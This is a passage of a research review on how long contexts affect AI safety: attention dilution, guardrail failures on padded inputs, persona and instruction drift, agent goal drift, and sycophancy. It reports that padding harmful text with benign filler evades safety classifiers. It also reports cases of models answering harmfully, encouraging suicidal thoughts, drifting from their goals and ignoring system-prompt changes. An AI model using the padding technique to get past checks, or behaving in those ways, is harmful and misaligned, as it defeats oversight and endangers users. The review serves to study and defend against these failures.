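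The researchers then kept the input at about 1,000 tokens and changed how much of it was hateful. Four of the six models produced harmful translations more often, by between 29 and 49 points, when the input contained one hateful passage and nine harmless ones than when it contained ten copies of the hateful passage.

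## Is the cause length itself or the shrinking share of relevant text?

The translation experiment changed the share of harmful text while keeping the length fixed. In ordinary long inputs, the share of relevant text falls because the total grows, so the effects of length and share are much harder to tell apart. The mathematics of attention gives a reason to expect dilution and a rough idea of how strong it could be.

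### The arithmetic of dilution

A model contains many attention heads, and each computes its own weights over the earlier tokens. A head scores each token by how well it matches the current one, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The last two steps, called softmax, make the weights sum to one.

Suppose that one token is relevant and scores a points more than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is:

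w = e^a / (e^a + n − 1)

With an advantage of 8, e^a is about 2,981. Among 1,000 tokens, the relevant one gets 2,981 ÷ (2,981 + 999), or about 75 percent of the weight. Among 100,000 tokens, it gets about 3 percent.

| Tokens in the input | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the relevant token when a = 8 | 75% | 23% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Advantage needed to keep the weight at 75% | 8.0 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

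The last row comes from solving the formula for a, which gives a = log(n − 1) + log(w ÷ (1 − w)), with natural logarithms. The second term doesn't depend on length, so the advantage has to grow with log n to keep the same weight, by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same requirement for irrelevant tokens whose scores vary at random. If the advantage stays fixed, the relevant token's weight tends to zero as the input grows.

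With k relevant tokens among n, their combined weight is k × e^a / (k × e^a + n − k), which depends on k and n only through the relevant share, k/n. A hundred relevant tokens among 100,000 therefore get the same 75 percent of the weight as one among 1,000. In this simple model, repeating the relevant text in proportion to context length prevents dilution.

The formula doesn't determine how large the advantage is in a real model. With an advantage of 20, the relevant token would keep 99.8 percent of the weight even among a million tokens. A signal with a small weight also isn't necessarily lost. A head adds up every token's contribution in proportion to its weight. If the irrelevant tokens contribute in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and later layers may still pick up a contribution with 3 percent of the weight.

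### Attention that adjusts to length

Several research groups have changed the softmax calculation to counter dilution. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplied each head's scores by s × log n, where s is an adjustable number and n is the number of tokens. If the relevant token originally scored d points more than the rest, its weight becomes n^(sd) / (n^(sd) + n − 1). This weight rises with length if s × d is greater than 1, and falls toward zero more slowly than before if s × d is less than 1. Models with this change retrieved key information from long inputs much better. Models that used it from the start of pretraining benefited most at unfamiliar lengths, though switching later also helped.

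In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified model, the critical rate for scaling attention scores is log n, where n is the context length. With too little scaling, all tokens collapse toward a single direction, and with too much, each token attends only to itself. The result helps justify the scaling used in YaRN, a method for extending context windows, and in Alibaba's Qwen models.

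Real text also contains near misses, which compete for weight far more strongly than the formula's identical irrelevant tokens. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the right scaling depends on how many tokens score close to the top one. Their theory includes as special cases the rates proposed in earlier work, which range from the square root of log n to the square of log n. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also traces the critical rate to the closest-matching tokens rather than the whole context.

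Some designs avoid the logarithm. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If k tokens share the top score and lead by enough, each gets a weight of 1/k no matter how much other text there is. *Learning to Focus* (2025) keeps softmax but sharpens it by a preset or learned factor. Doubling the advantage from 8 to 16 would raise the relevant token's weight among 100,000 tokens from 3 to 99 percent. But unless the factor grows with length, a long enough context will still dilute that weight.

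Work from the second half of 2026 suggests that dilution remains a practical difficulty. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document at the million-token scale to dilution. It separately tests scaling the attention scores by log n and scoring whole documents first so that the model attends only to a shortlist. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one scaling factor can't suit every head and adjusts each head separately.

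Heads also give a lot of weight to "attention sinks", usually the first few tokens, which absorb attention when no other token is strongly relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that losing half the weight to a sink does more harm at a million tokens than at 4,000, because the other half is spread over far more text.

The improvements in retrieval are good evidence that dilution can make a model worse at finding information, but they don't show that it makes a model less likely to refuse.

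### What LongGuard measured

*LongGuard* tests the question on safety classifiers, called guardrails, rather than on chat models. The researchers took short safe and unsafe texts from 17 existing test sets and used them to build inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. In one version, they surrounded each text with Wikipedia passages, leaving out any that a guardrail had marked unsafe. In the other, they repeated an unsafe text until it filled the input. They tested 15 guardrail configurations, some of which were strict and loose settings of the same model.

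With the Wikipedia passages, the guardrails' average recall (the share of unsafe texts they recognised) fell from 76.0 to 25.1 percent, or about 51 points. When the unsafe text was repeated to the same length, so that it kept its full share of the input, recall fell from 85.4 to 67.5 percent, or about 18 points. The researchers attribute this smaller fall to effects of length, such as the limits of context windows and unfamiliar positions. The other 33 points of the larger fall appeared only when harmless text took up the space.

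The results for individual guardrails imply that recall had already fallen by an average of about 29 points at 4,000 words, which is short compared with most modern context windows. The loss varied widely between guardrails. WildGuard went from recognising 86 percent of unsafe texts to almost none, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84 to 69 percent. Recall also fell when the filler wasn't Wikipedia text. Six of the guardrails lost an average of 41 points with real conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

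The researchers then measured how much attention the last token of the input, from which a guardrail produces its verdict, gave to the unsafe text in six guardrails. This attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level when they added harmless text, and rose when they repeated the unsafe text.

Over the same range, the unsafe text's share of the input shrank about 128-fold, far more than the attention to it fell. The guardrails must have weighted the unsafe text heavily, as the formula predicts when the advantage is large, but not heavily enough to keep detecting it.

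A guardrail's verdict depends on the scores, or logits, it gives the answers "unsafe" and "safe". As harmless text grew, the margin of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six guardrails, and in several it often became negative, which changes the verdict to "safe". When the unsafe text was repeated, the margin stayed about the same or rose slightly in most of the guardrails.

Attention, margin and recall all fall as inputs grow, so they would be correlated even if none of them affected the others. The researchers therefore removed the part of each that length predicts and correlated what was left, using 48 combinations of guardrail and length. These partial correlations were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. They are consistent with diluted attention narrowing the margin and the narrower margin causing missed texts, but,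 as the researchers acknowledge, they don't prove causation. Stable differences between the six guardrails could also produce some of the correlation, because each guardrail contributes eight of the 48 points.

Two interventions are better evidence of a cause. In inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the researchers masked everything except the unsafe text and the fixed parts of the prompt, and the guardrails' recall rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. When the researchers left an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the unsafe text, the guardrails flagged only 24.0 percent of inputs as unsafe. They conclude that recall recovered because the unsafe text remained, not because the input was shorter.

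The second result shows that a short visible input isn't enough. The guardrails also raised false alarms in about a quarter of cases when they had nothing unsafe to read, so some of their correct verdicts in the other conditions may have been lucky.

In the other intervention, the researchers chose the 5 percent of heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe text and multiplied the attention these heads gave it. Recall rose by 1.5 points when they doubled this attention and by 6.4 points when they multiplied it by eight. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads did not improve recall. Attention to the unsafe text therefore affects the verdict, but the eightfold increase recovered less than a third of what masking the filler did, so weak attention in these heads explains only part of the failure.

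### What repetition can hide

Repeating an unsafe text keeps its share constant, but it also gives the guardrail many more chances to detect it. A 100-word text fits into 32,000 words about 320 times. If length reduced a guardrail's chance of detecting any given copy to 1 percent, and the chances were independent, it would still detect at least one copy 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^320). The chances aren't independent, because the copies are identical, but repetition could still hide a large effect of length. The 18-point fall is therefore probably an underestimate, although a text repeated hundreds of times is also an unusual input, which may itself cause a guardrail to make errors.

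The attention measurements don't explain those 18 points. In the six guardrails the researchers examined, repetition caused no systematic fall in the margin, and the paper treats this as a case with no drop in recall. But average recall across all 15 configurations did drop, and most of that loss may have occurred in the guardrails whose attention the researchers didn't measure.

Share of the input doesn't fully explain the larger fall either. At the same length and share, guardrails recognised unsafe text 1.7 to 4.5 points more often when the filler was about the same subject than when it was random. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to the risk. Lu and colleagues found the reverse in chat models, which were least safe when the document matched the harmful instruction. A related document may make danger easier to recognise but also make an instruction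 to discuss its subject seem more reasonable. Only the second effect could weaken a chat model's refusals, and it wouldn't appear in a guardrail that only labels text.

A guardrail's failure is uncertain evidence about a chat model's disposition. The guardrail has to detect one bad passage in a text that may be otherwise irrelevant, whereas a chat model usually has to answer a request, which probably gets far more attention than a passing sentence. In Fu and colleagues' tests, almost all the chat models still responded safely to openly harmful requests at 64,000 tokens. That would have been impossible if dilution affected requests on the scale that *LongGuard* found for guardrails.

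Dilution may matter more when the chat model has to notice something that nobody points out, such as a warning sign in an old message. *LongGuard* gives some support for this. The heads that attended most to unsafe text in the guardrails were largely the same ones as in the general-purpose models that developers had built them from. At 32,000 words, the guardrails' best heads gave the unsafe text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the original models' best heads did, so training had strengthened an existing ability. A general-purpose model without that training might overlook such text even more easily. It would then be failing to recognise harm, rather than becoming less disposed to refuse it.

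### Distance and unfamiliar lengths

In the formula, dilution changes n but not the advantage. Distance could reduce the advantage, because many models encode position so that the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The same words might then score lower from 30,000 tokens away than from the previous sentence, even if no other text competed with them. Dilution can't explain why accuracy fell in Du and colleagues' experiment with masked padding, but this effect of distance would.

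*LongGuard* also found that guardrails recognised unsafe text more often at the beginning or end of an input than in the middle. For text written by users, the difference grew from about 7 points at 250 words to 31 at 16,000. The inputs being compared had the same length and the same share of unsafe text, so dilution in the simple formula can't explain the difference. Distance can't fully explain it either, because text at the beginning is furthest from the verdict, yet guardrails still recognised it more often than text in the middle. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), models give more attention to both ends of the context whether or not the text there is relevant.

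Another possibility is that models behave differently at lengths they rarely saw in post-training. *LongGuard* notes that developers train and test guardrails almost entirely on short texts. A guardrail may therefore have learned to judge a paragraph but not to find one bad paragraph in a long document. Similarly, if a chat model's refusal training used mostly short exchanges, its refusals may depend partly on the exchange being short. They could then weaken in long exchanges even if the model attended fully to the request.

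*FocuSFT* shows that training can change how much attention the relevant text gets, even when the context length stays the same. On a 4,096-token record of an agent's work, a model with ordinary fine-tuning gave 13.5 percent of its attention to the content of the context, compared with 41.4 percent after a different form of fine-tuning designed to counter dilution.

This also makes unfamiliar length hard to separate from dilution. If training on long inputs made a model's refusals more reliable, that could be because the model had become used to long inputs or because it had learned to attend more strongly to harmful requests relative to the surrounding text.

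The weight in the dilution formula falls smoothly, so a sudden change in behaviour near the longest inputs used in training would suggest that unfamiliar length is the cause. But dilution could also change a yes-or-no answer suddenly, when the margin crosses zero. Measuring the margin as well as the answer would help distinguish these explanations, as would checking whether the change occurs at a different length after developers train the same model on longer inputs.

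### A formula for when a conversation tips

Johnson and Huo (2025), two physicists at George Washington University, propose a mechanism in which the meaning of the earlier text matters much more than its quantity. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* analyses a single attention head that repeatedly produces either a good output, G, or a bad one, B. "Bad" can mean false, irrelevant or dangerous, depending on the application.

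The two possible outputs, G and B, are vectors, or lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors, written G·B, is large when they are long and point in similar directions. At every step, the head combines the prompt and its own earlier output into one context vector, then outputs whichever of G and B has the larger dot product with it.

Suppose the prompt, P, favours the good output. The head begins by producing G, and each G joins the context. Normally this would reinforce the choice. But if G·B is larger than G·G, which can happen when B is the longer vector, each good output moves the context a little toward the bad one. Eventually these small pushes outweigh the prompt, and the output tips after n* good steps:

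n* ≈ e^(P·G − G·G) × [P·(G − B)] / [G·(B − G)] − g

The numerator is how strongly the prompt favors good over bad, and the denominator is how strongly each good output pushes toward bad. The exponential is the prompt's attention weight relative to that of one good output. The last term, g, is the number of good words already in the prompt.

As an invented example, suppose the prompt's preference is 2, its relative weight is 3, each good output pushes by 0.5, and g is 0. The tipping point is then 3 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = 12. After twelve good outputs, the head starts producing bad ones and keeps doing so.

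Johnson and Huo call this a "nonlinear dilution effect", because the prompt's share of attention shrinks as the answer grows. Dilution by padding is different. Text unrelated to both the good and bad outputs has dot products near zero with them, so it adds almost nothing to the pull toward either. It increases the total by which softmax divides, but that reduces both pulls in the same proportion. Johnson and Huo use the first part of this argument to show that saying "please" to a model should make almost no difference. By the same reasoning, adding 100,000 tokens of recipes unrelated to either output shouldn't change the tipping point.

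The group has since tested the idea on complete models. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) mainly concerns models that run offline on phones. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, extended the formula to conversations and represented good and bad by averages over sample phrases. The journal *Patterns* published the work on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

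In one test, seven models answered three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous, and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula predicted whether bad output would appear immediately or after some good output. It was right in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 without two borderline ones. The prediction is coarse, and the models were GPT-2 and others of an older kind, without a chatbot's post-training, so the test provides little evidence about how a trained disposition weakens.

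The evidence from real conversations bears more directly on length. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies in chats that Stanford researchers had collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. They estimated odds ratios for a bad reply, where 1 means no association and higher values mean a bad reply is more likely. The ratio was 4.73 for the share of earlier content that was bad, 2.70 for a bad user message just before the reply, and 1.04 for the length of the conversation so far, with a 95 percent interval from 0.92 to 1.17 for length.

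Because Johnson and Huo's analysis adjusts for earlier bad content, this result doesn't rule out explanations based on length, though they say it does. If length causes a model's first bad replies and those replies lead to more, the adjustment removes much of the effect of length. Earlier bad content may also be associated with later bad replies because some people and subjects drew out bad replies from the beginning. The data do suggest that length adds little to predictions of further bad replies once one knows how badly a conversation has already gone.

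Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids some of these problems. Researchers asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two orders. In one order every answer was undesirable, and in the other every answer was acceptable. The user's questions had the same content and length both times, so neither can explain the difference. The 2025 formula adds up the words of a prompt without regard to their order, so under that formula order should matter mainly because an early answer becomes part of the context for later ones.

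### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each of these mechanisms differs from dilution in at least one prediction. The tests below start from a long input in which neutral padding surrounds a small amount of relevant text.

| Alternative to dilution | Test | Result if dilution is the cause | Result if the alternative is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Mask the padding but keep every token's position | Behaviour returns to normal | Behaviour stays changed |
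| Unfamiliar length | Replace the padding with relevant text that doesn't repeat itself | Behaviour returns to normal | Behaviour stays changed |
| Tipping formula | Replace the padding with equally long text that leans toward good or bad output | Little difference between the two versions | The direction of the text decides the outcome |

The second test has the same weakness as repetition, because adding relevant text also adds evidence. It works best for questions that a single piece of evidence can settle.

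Studies have run versions of the first test on two kinds of task. Masking the padding restored much of the guardrails' recall in *LongGuard*, but small models in Du and colleagues' experiment still lost a lot of accuracy. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A guardrail only has to detect unsafe content, which harmless text can obscure. A model solving a problem has to connect the question to particular facts, and a long gap between them may interfere even when the padding is masked. Refusing an openly harmful request is like the guardrail's task, but when the model has to piece together the harmful aim from scattered parts, refusing is more like solving a problem. The two kinds of refusal could therefore fail in long contexts for different reasons.

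## Do instructions and personas fade as a session grows?

A standing instruction, such as to answer only in French, exists only in the context, so its influence could weaken as the session grows. The same is true of a persona if a developer assigns it by telling the model to play a character. Without such an instruction, the model uses its default persona, the helpful and rather cautious assistant that post-training produces, which doesn't depend on any text in the context. If long sessions only weaken the influence of text at the start of the context, an assigned persona should fade toward the default, and the default shouldn't change.

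### The first measurements of drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the context. One might be told to be joyful and the other to reply in French. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the message the chatbot had received with a test question, and had it answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating how likely it was to be in French.

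In one study, two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other in 200 conversations, each copy given a system prompt chosen at random from a set of 100. The copies followed their own prompts less and less, and the drift was significant within eight rounds. Each copy also gradually adopted the other's prompt, which it could pick up only from the other's messages.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring the share of a model's attention that went to its system prompt as it generated text. That share stayed roughly constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

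In the measurements, the prompt's share of attention hardly fell while the model was writing, but it dropped when the other speaker took a turn. Simple dilution would lower the share no matter who wrote the tokens. Suppose a 100-token prompt stands at the start of a 1,000-token conversation and the model spreads its attention evenly, so that the prompt gets 10 percent. If the model writes 250 tokens, the prompt's share should fall to 8 percent, and if the user then writes another 250, it should fall to 6.7 percent.

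The paper's explanation is geometric. In its simplified setup, the text a language model generates stays within a narrow range of directions set by what it has already read, while text from someone else can point elsewhere and widen that range. A version of dilution could still fit if attention weighted the user's words much more heavily than the model's own, but then the number of tokens would no longer be the main factor.

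This evidence does not establish that lost attention causes drift. The paper describes the finding as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two, and many other things change between rounds. The attention figures also come from 12 conversations and a single attention head in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, while the drift figures come from the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Instructions and assigned personas over longer conversations

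*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models over 50 turns. Simulated users asked everyday questions and set rules taken from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns. When the user gave one rule at the start, the share of replies that obeyed it fell by 26 percent on average between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by at most 12 percent.

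In another version, the user replaced the rule every ten turns, and each time obedience returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. If the amount of text made models worse at following instructions, they should have followed a rule given at turn 41 less well than one given at turn 1. The decline seems to come from what falls between an instruction and the answer.

Obedience did fall faster after each replacement than it had after the first turn. Length might be the cause, but so might the old rules and the replies that had followed them, which were still in the context. The 26 percent figure may also partly reflect missing rules. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers dropped the oldest part, which could remove a first-turn rule altogether. Missing rules can't explain every decline, because obedience still fell by 27 percent in a version where rules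 were added or replaced at random and the rules in force were never more than about 15 turns old.

Assigned personas fade too. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut off each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one. The longest dialogues reached between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, which was well within the context windows.

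The personas faded in both kinds of dialogue, but faster when the user wanted ordinary help, even after the researchers adjusted for token counts. The models' measured personality traits and vocabulary moved toward those of the same models without a persona, rather than becoming erratic.

At the start of a session, models playing a persona answered harmful questions more often than the same models without one. As the persona faded, they refused more often. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, explained how to hurt someone at first but refused after 102 rounds. So a longer session can strengthen a trained disposition if it mainly weakens an instruction that was working against that disposition.

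Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the persona's description. That would explain why the persona fades, but not why interviews preserved it better at similar token counts. In an interview, the model keeps answering in character, and each answer is another example for it to continue.

### What real coding sessions do to the default persona

The default persona can shift as well, although the context contains no description of it to dilute. For *ContextEcho*, Ding and colleagues collected 57 sessions from 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. At several points in each session, they asked a throwaway copy questions such as which programming language it liked best or whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs.

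A judge model gave 3 points to an answer in the usual cautious style, such as one beginning "I don't have personal preferences", and 0 to an answer that simply picked Python. For comparison, the tested model also answered the same questions after matched, meaningless filler.

In one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler. Among models tested at all 12 points of the session, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B, which became slightly more reserved, to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of Nvidia's models. Of the 22 models that were also asked plain factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 showed no gap on them, so the models hadn't just become confused.

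The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 5 to test which features of the sessions changed the model's manner. Shuffling the session or replacing it with a real one from unrelated work changed the size of the shift by no more than 0.02 points. Content-free text did not have the same effect, and after two kinds of it the model scored 0.17 to 0.20 points higher than after real work. The cause therefore seems to be something real work sessions have in common, perhaps the direct first-person voice in which an agent reports what it is doing.

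However, filler seems to account for most of Sonnet 5's drop relative to a fresh chat. Earlier turns in the context may loosen a model's manner, whatever they contain.

The shift also came early. The table shows the gap between the real session and filler for four Claude models near the start of the long session. A step is one action by the agent, and each figure has a margin of error of up to about half a point.

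| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Three of the models had shifted by step 25, and the fourth never shifted. Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's shift was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank very slightly.

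In the main tests, the model saw only a window of about 30,000 characters, or some 7,500 tokens, however far the session had run. Because the shift didn't grow, those tests show that late material has no more effect than early material, but they are weak evidence about the effect of length. When the researchers supplied whole sessions, the gap changed by only 0.01 points from beginning to end. But the plausible range for that change was −0.17 to 0.18, and the average gap was only 0.165, so the data are consistent with the gap doubling or vanishing.

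The size and even the sign of the effect also depend on the judge. For Sonnet 5, the effect pooled across five judges averaged only 0.037 points, about 1 percent of the scale. The judges did agree that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 shifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September 2026, the researchers added newer models and found a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

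The 23 models were continuing a Claude transcript, so some of what the study counts as drift may be imitation of that transcript. The transcript's source seems to matter, because the same model shifted about twice as far after Claude Code sessions as after Codex ones.

The questions concern tone and stated preferences. A model that names a favourite programming language has lost a habit of speech, which is very different from losing a safeguard. The study's closest test of independent judgment is one of obedience, in which the user asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Four older Claude models broke this rule more often after real sessions than after filler, by 18 to 53 percentage points. The instruction came at the very end and the filler was as long as the real sessions, so neither distance from the instruction nor context length can explain the difference. When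 the user asked for an exact string of JSON, a data format, Sonnet 4.6's compliance did not drop.

### Which conversations move a model off its default persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that made *LongSafety*, measured models' personas using their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. They had three open-weight models answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as themselves, then averaged each model's activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average across roles to the default assistant. A model's position along it indicates how closely its internal state resembles that of its default persona.

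The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Models stayed near the default when the subject was coding or writing. They moved well away from it when a user talked through emotional troubles, as in therapy, or discussed the nature and self-awareness of AI. All four subjects had the same turn limit, so the number of turns can't easily explain why only two of them moved the model so far.

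A model's persona seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. The latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model ended up, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. If each emotional message pushed the model a little further, the message should have predicted those movements better. The history still matters indirectly, since what people write at turn 15 depends on the fourteen turns before it.

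A model's position on the axis is somewhat related to how safely it behaves. In a two-turn test, the researchers gave a model a role and asked it something innocuous, then asked a harmful question. The further the role had moved the model from its default, the more often it tended to answer harmfully (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Pushing the models' activations toward the assistant end made role-play jailbreaks less successful, so the relationship is probably partly causal.

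One of the paper's cases closely resembles OpenAI's hotline example. Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, moved steadily away from the assistant persona, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. There is no version of the conversation with neutral turns in place of the distressed ones, so we can't tell how much its length contributed. But if the latest message matters as much as the regression suggests, the same despair in a much shorter chat might have had a similar effect.

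Coding kept models close to their default persona in this study but moved them away from it in *ContextEcho*, apparently because the two studies measure different things. Ding and colleagues took Qwen 3 32B after a coding session and pushed its activations back toward the assistant end of the axis. Its internal position recovered, but its answers about preferences didn't, and the judge scored them slightly worse. A model can apparently talk about its favourite language while its activations remain near the assistant end of the axis.

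### Goal drift in agents

An agent can also drift from a goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with a system prompt instructing them to minimise carbon emissions but to pursue profit first as a means to that end. The researchers tested whether the models would switch back to minimising emissions when the profit phase ended.

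All four models did worse the longer they had spent pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was a slight failure to sell the wrong ones.

Longer periods added both tokens and examples of the agent buying for profit, so the researchers used two controls to try to separate their effects. The first replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower and barely rose with length, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell old holdings. The second kept the user's messages but replaced each of the agent's replies with a sentence of random characters. Drift rose with the number of replies, as the agents increasingly copied the nonsense.

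The first control is good evidence that neither token count nor distance from the system prompt is the main cause, but it also removed the turns, so it can't rule out the turns themselves. The second is harder to interpret because an agent that answers in gibberish can't trade at all. The scoring counts this as complete drift, but the agent has lost an ability, not adopted a different goal. Models more prone to copying tended to have drifted more in the original test, though most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. The evidence does fit the account of many-shot jailbreaking in which a model continues the pattern in its examples.

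In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time the goal was profit, and stakeholders sent messages pressing for lower emissions. Over 30 steps, every newer model held to its goal apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the same models take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted during its own 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal. The histories covered the same number of steps, so what the earlier agent had done mattered more than how long it had run.

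A model's own record can have the same effect. In another test, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that doesn't reason before answering kept pursuing profit. They weren't obviously wrong to give the record some weight, since 15 consistent decisions are evidence of what somebody wanted. But the system prompt was explicit, and an agent is hard to control if changing its system prompt doesn't redirect it.

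Most models drifted more when they inherited 32 steps of the wrong behaviour than when they inherited 16. Menon and colleagues take this as a sign that context length may matter. But the longer history also contained twice as many examples of the wrong behaviour, and without neutral filler the two effects can't be separated. In a second simulation, where agents ranked patients in an emergency room, nearly all the models recovered after inheriting a bad history, so the effect of the examples also depends on the task.

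### Turns, tokens or content?

Token count seems to be the weakest candidate cause in these studies. A message as long as the whole profit phase produced little goal drift, and a new rule at turn 41 worked about as well as one at turn 1. The best evidence that token count matters is that Sonnet 5's manner became looser after meaningless filler, but that filler was split into turns, so the turns could be the cause.

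*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested the effect of extra turns more directly. Agents scored 0.778 on a set of tasks when they received the whole request in a single turn. They scored 0.734 when the user gave the final request first and spent the later turns confirming that nothing had changed, and 0.469 when the user revised the request over the same number of turns, with messages of comparable length. Only about a seventh of the total loss came from having more turns. This may slightly understate the effect of extra turns, because each confirmation also reminds the agent that the request still stands.

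Content matters most in nearly every case where researchers held length or the number of turns roughly constant. It also determines the direction of the change. A model playing a vampire went back to its cautious default when asked for recipes, emotional disclosures moved other models away from their defaults, and a predecessor's bad trades led some agents to make more bad trades.

The gradual loss of a single rule in Canaverde and colleagues' conversations is the hardest case to attribute to one cause. Distance or dilution is plausible because the questions in between were ordinary and contained no arguments against the rule. But each time a model broke the rule, that reply stayed in the context as an example of ignoring it. Researchers could separate these explanations by editing the transcript so that every earlier reply obeys the rule. Distance or dilution must be at work if obedience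 at turn 50 still falls, whereas steady obedience would mean the model had been copying its earlier lapses.

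## Do long conversations make a model agree more or change its views?

Besides extra tokens, a long conversation contains information about the user, many of the model's own friendly replies, and perhaps new arguments. Any of these could make the model agree more readily or answer differently when asked for its view.

### Agreement after 32,000 tokens

The October 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied several of these separately. It counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if the answer endorsed a claim that called for correction, or failed to challenge it. Agreeing with a true claim didn't count. In one example, a landlord ignored black mold until the user's daughter became ill, and the user plans to ruin his ratings with fake reviews from several accounts. A good answer accepts the user's anger but objects to the fake reviews.

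Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the 3,298 test messages in the voices of 953 fictional users. Each message uses a user trait that makes disagreement awkward, such as expertise in one field that the user treats as authority in another. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 answers. In all 24 mismatches, it flagged an answer the humans had accepted, so the rates are probably a little high, though this matters less when comparing conditions.

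Each long context was about 32,000 tokens. One was a fixed run of 89 messages on mathematics, science and coding. The others contained chats in which a fictional user asked for help with emails, translations or personal problems, sometimes mixed with the technical messages. The researchers tried each context with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user at the start. The table shows the average change across 14 models, in percentage points.

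| Text before the test message | Change without a profile | Further change from a matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (the rate was about 22%) | +6.97 |
| Science and coding | −1.45 | +3.87 |
| About 10% personal chat, the rest science | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| About 50% personal chat, the rest science | +2.55 | +1.8 |
| The same user's personal chat | +1.70 | +1.82 |
| A different user's personal chat | +2.2 | +2.8 |

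The science text doesn't support the idea that length makes models agree more. The 95 percent range for its effect on agreement is −1.8 to −1.1, which excludes even a small average rise. A second analysis of the same data also points to a fall, but its margin of error includes zero, so it's safer to conclude that agreement didn't rise than that it fell. Because the effect is averaged over 14 models, agreement could still have risen in a few of them.

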